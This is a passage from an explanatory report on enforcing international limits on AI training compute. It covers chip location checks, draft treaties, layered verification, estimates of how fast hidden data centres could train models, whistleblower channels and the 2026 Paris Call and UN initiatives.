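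Smugglers have a considerable incentive to try to defeat the check. If a $25,000 chip sells for twice as much in China, a smuggler who moves 10,000 of them gains $250 million before costs. Spending $1,000 per chip to defeat the check would leave most of that profit. The check would still make smuggling more complicated, and a manufacturer could fix any flaw it learned about, at least on chips whose owners install updates.

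Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, much like the seals nuclear inspectors use, since no chip can resist every attack by a capable state. Those signs are useful only if someone sees them, so this standard suits a data centre in Malaysia that admits inspectors. It does little about chips already in China, where only a limit that keeps working without inspections would help.

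### Chips without the feature

Location checks are harder to add to chips already in use. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with the security features that these checks use, so older models would need another method. Newer ones may need only a software update, but an owner who wants to avoid tracking will not install it. The Chip Security Act covers chips already in use only when someone exports or transfers them.

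Licences and networking limits probably have to be built into new chips to resist a determined owner, so they would not cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. More uncovered chips would be sold while the limits are being developed, which would take 18 months by the fastest estimate. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling each year, it will grow about fivefold in that time.

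Once every new chip had the feature, older chips would make up a shrinking share of the total but would become more attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid the limits. Governments would have to track them by other means until they wore out or became too inefficient to run.

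## Enforcing a shared limit between rival states

Export controls and state laws work because a government can fine or prosecute whoever breaks them. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, nobody could fine or prosecute whichever country cheated. Each would have to check on the other, and would be tempted to cheat if it suspected the other of cheating.

### Three jobs for inspectors

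Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a shared limit into three jobs. Inspectors have to keep known data centres within the rules, make sure every new chip goes to a known data centre, and find any large hidden stock of existing chips. They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and collected 15 kinds of measure for known sites, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden sites.

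Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a specific amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit, at 10^24 FLOP. The "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets it at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set it at 10^27 and would require a licence for training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. The other four proposals concentrate on verification and leave the limit open: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and those by Akash Wasil and colleagues, Ben Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

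| Proposal | Ban above | Measures for known sites (of 15) | For new chips (of 11) | For hidden sites (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | Open | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | Open | 9 | 3 | 5 |
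| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Open | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Scher and Thiergart | Open | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Two of the four proposals that would ban large training runs include no way to find a hidden site. This is a problem, although a proposal with many such measures is not necessarily a good one.

The limits also differ greatly in what they would forbid. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed xAI's Grok-3, while a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek's V3, which used less than a hundredth as much compute as Grok-3. Miotti and colleagues would also cap the speed of any cluster at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. At 35 percent of peak speed, such a cluster would take nine years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice an illegal run at a legal site.

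### A treaty that gathers the chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

The draft treaty starts with an executive council of the United States and China, either of which could veto any decision. Within 120 days, every set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. They would still own the chips and could keep running existing models.

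Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. The developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. Further training of models that existed before the treaty could use no more than 10^23 FLOP. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

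Members could normally sell chips to each other, but not to countries outside the treaty. This would reverse the American policy of keeping advanced chips from China, which is a reason for China to join but also for the United States to refuse.

The clause on surprise inspections has a serious flaw because the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Blocking an inspection would look like guilt, but it would not show what was in the building. If the council does approve an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. The timetable for gathering chips is also optimistic. The treaty gives members 120 days to gather all of them, while Scher and colleagues' own search plan allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s.

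### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes the rules as given and asks how states could check them. It proposes six layers of evidence, each of which might eventually be enough to show that a state was complying:

- security features in the chips, which sign records of what the chips ran;
- taps on the network, which copy data passing between chips;
- sensors for power use and similar readings, combined with re-running parts of the declared work;
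- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

The technical layers still need a lot of research, while whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin with little preparation.

Using several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the violator would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping. But a state that staffs a secret project with a few loyal people weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence at the same time.

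A state that wants to cheat will also look for the weakest point in the system. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at known sites but only 30 percent of hidden sites, the state would do better to build a hidden site, with a 70 percent chance of avoiding detection. Better checks at known sites would not change that chance.

### How long a hidden site would need

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, running at 35 percent of peak speed, would need just over three days to reach 10^24 FLOP:

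10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.35) ≈ 289,000 seconds

The same calculation gives these times for other sites and limits.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years |
| 100 | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years | Over 900 years |

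Satellites become unreliable at detecting computing sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. To rule out a violation of a 10^27 FLOP ban within a year, inspectors would have to find sites as small as about 92,000 H100s, which is realistic. Lowering the ban to 10^24 FLOP would require them to find sites as small as 92 H100s, which is unrealistic.

This seems to favour a high limit, but a high limit gives less protection as the computing needed for a dangerous capability falls. Suppose the capability takes 10^27 FLOP today and the requirement halves every eight months, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The requirement would fall to 10^26 FLOP after 27 months and to 10^25 after 53. The smallest site that could reach the capability within a year would shrink from 92,000 H100s to 9,200 and then to 920. After about 26 months, or 16 to 45 months across Ho and colleagues' range,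 inspectors who can find only sites above 10,000 H100s could no longer find every site able to reach the capability.

A lower legal limit gives more protection against developers who obey it. If the danger begins at 10^27 and the limit is 10^24, a legal run could reach the capability only after algorithms improved a thousandfold, which takes more than six years at the central rate. But a lower limit doesn't slow down a hidden site, because the time a violator needs depends on how much compute the capability takes, whatever the treaty permits. The best choice is therefore probably to set the limit well below the estimated danger level and focus the search for hidden sites on those large enough to reach that level. Smaller breaches would go unnoticed, and each side would have to tolerate some suspicion about them.

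Hidden sites could also share a training run over ordinary networks. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would together reach 10^27 FLOP in 11 months if splitting the work didn't slow them down. However, a treaty would slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because researchers need compute to test new ideas.

### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could do the other two jobs even under a much lower limit, because each has a crude but reliable last resort. If inspectors cannot tell what a known data centre is doing, they can cut its power. If they cannot track a chip factory's output, they can halt production, and only a few factories make advanced AI chips. Inspectors have no such last resort for hidden sites, because they must find a site before they can shut it down.

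If every new chip went to a known site, the stock of hidden chips could no longer grow, and the search for them would be needed mainly at the start of an agreement. Perhaps a million chips have no known owner or location. Together in one place, they could perform 10^27 operations in about a month, although a site that large would be very hard to hide.

Power records could narrow the search for hidden data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, because smelters use as much electricity as a large data centre and could conceal one. This approach becomes impractical for small sites.

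### What insiders and spies could add

A large AI project involves many people who might report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the builders and suppliers of the data centres. It recommends regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer cannot easily keep a potential whistleblower away from the inspectors. Scher and colleagues also propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad.

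The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends heavily on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. In a simple model where 200 people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. With 30 people it is 26 percent. With 200 people who are each ten times less likely to report it, it is 18 percent. Nobody knows how likely insiders really are to report a site, but the chance is probably lowest in a state that watches its scientists closely. AI systems that do more of the engineering would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

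Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. But states may be reluctant to share evidence that reveals their sources, and a rival may dismiss the evidence they do share as fabricated.

### Law, sovereignty and the response to a violation

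Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically possible. They point out that legal, commercial and political obstacles could stop an agreement sooner than technical ones. They do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Some legal problems with a treaty are already clear. If the American government took private chips to comply with it, the Constitution would require compensating the owners. A ban on publishing AI research would raise free-speech questions that American courts left unresolved in a 1979 case about nuclear secrets. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but probably could not sign the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

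Military data centres are even harder to check. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but those sites are where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

An agreement also needs a response to cheating. When the evidence is ambiguous, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking for an explanation, inspecting more closely or temporarily halting work at the site. For a serious violation, the options include sanctions, an end to chip sales, retaliation in kind and, at the extreme, sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues' draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in that time, and action against it might come too late.

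The draft treaty explicitly permits military strikes as a last resort and asks other members not to retaliate. Its precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but an attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so each may doubt the other's threat to strike. A threat to resume large training runs is easier to believe, but carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

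### How far governments have gone

Governments are still discussing common tests and incident alerts, and neither of the two main initiatives of November 2026 sets a limit on training compute.

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted about 50 politicians, researchers and company heads for talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers promised to let independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures would be useful in a verification system, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

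The signatories of the Paris Call were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The US Treasury secretary took part, but neither the United States nor China signed. The call therefore does not address distrust between the two countries that matter most.

Two weeks later, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight, Digi24 reported in *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. His term ends this month, so his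 successor will have to pursue the idea.

China and the United States have given different reasons for caution. CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023) reports that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI that year, China's ambassador accused unnamed developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' technology. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President Vance, who was unsure about pausing dangerous AI development because China might not pause too. Verification could ease Vance's concern, and easier access to chips might ease China's.

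### Whether such a regime is workable or desirable

Critics can point out that the necessary tools do not exist yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. They work only while chip production is concentrated enough, and developing them and getting them into wide use could take about as long as that concentration lasts.

Advocates can reply that even an imperfect agreement would greatly reduce what a violator could do. A hidden site of 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations a year, while Colossus 2, which operates openly, has about 150 times as much compute. This argument is good for an agreement meant to last a few years, but it weakens as the compute required for dangerous capabilities falls.

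Advocates of a limit disagree about how long it has to last. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that no fixed amount of compute can prevent violations indefinitely. It would use verification to understand the newest models and prepare defences before their capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough against superintelligence, so they want a halt that can last decades. To keep algorithms from undermining the halt, they would ban research that makes training much cheaper, allows it to be spread across many small sites or produces better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some companies.

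That is the most troubling part of the plan, because it would let governments decide which scientific questions people may study, and an authoritarian state could use the same powers against its critics. The world would also give up some of the benefits of better AI, although specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars could continue.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries these risks, but expect the present course to concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, one to ten people might end up in charge of it. They also think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is enough to justify the treaty's downsides. Their argument is strong for readers who share that estimate but much weaker for those who think superintelligence is distant or easy to control.

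Their plan may also have become harder to carry out. In August 2025, they judged that existing models could not yet do much to help build a superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models are far more capable now, so inspectors would probably also have to monitor how people use them, which would mean seeing much more private information.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose that countries first voluntarily exchange information, such as how many large data centres each has, then jointly test verification methods, and only later agree to a binding limit. The early steps would be useful even if the United States and China never agreed on a ban, because each would learn how well it could check the other's claims.
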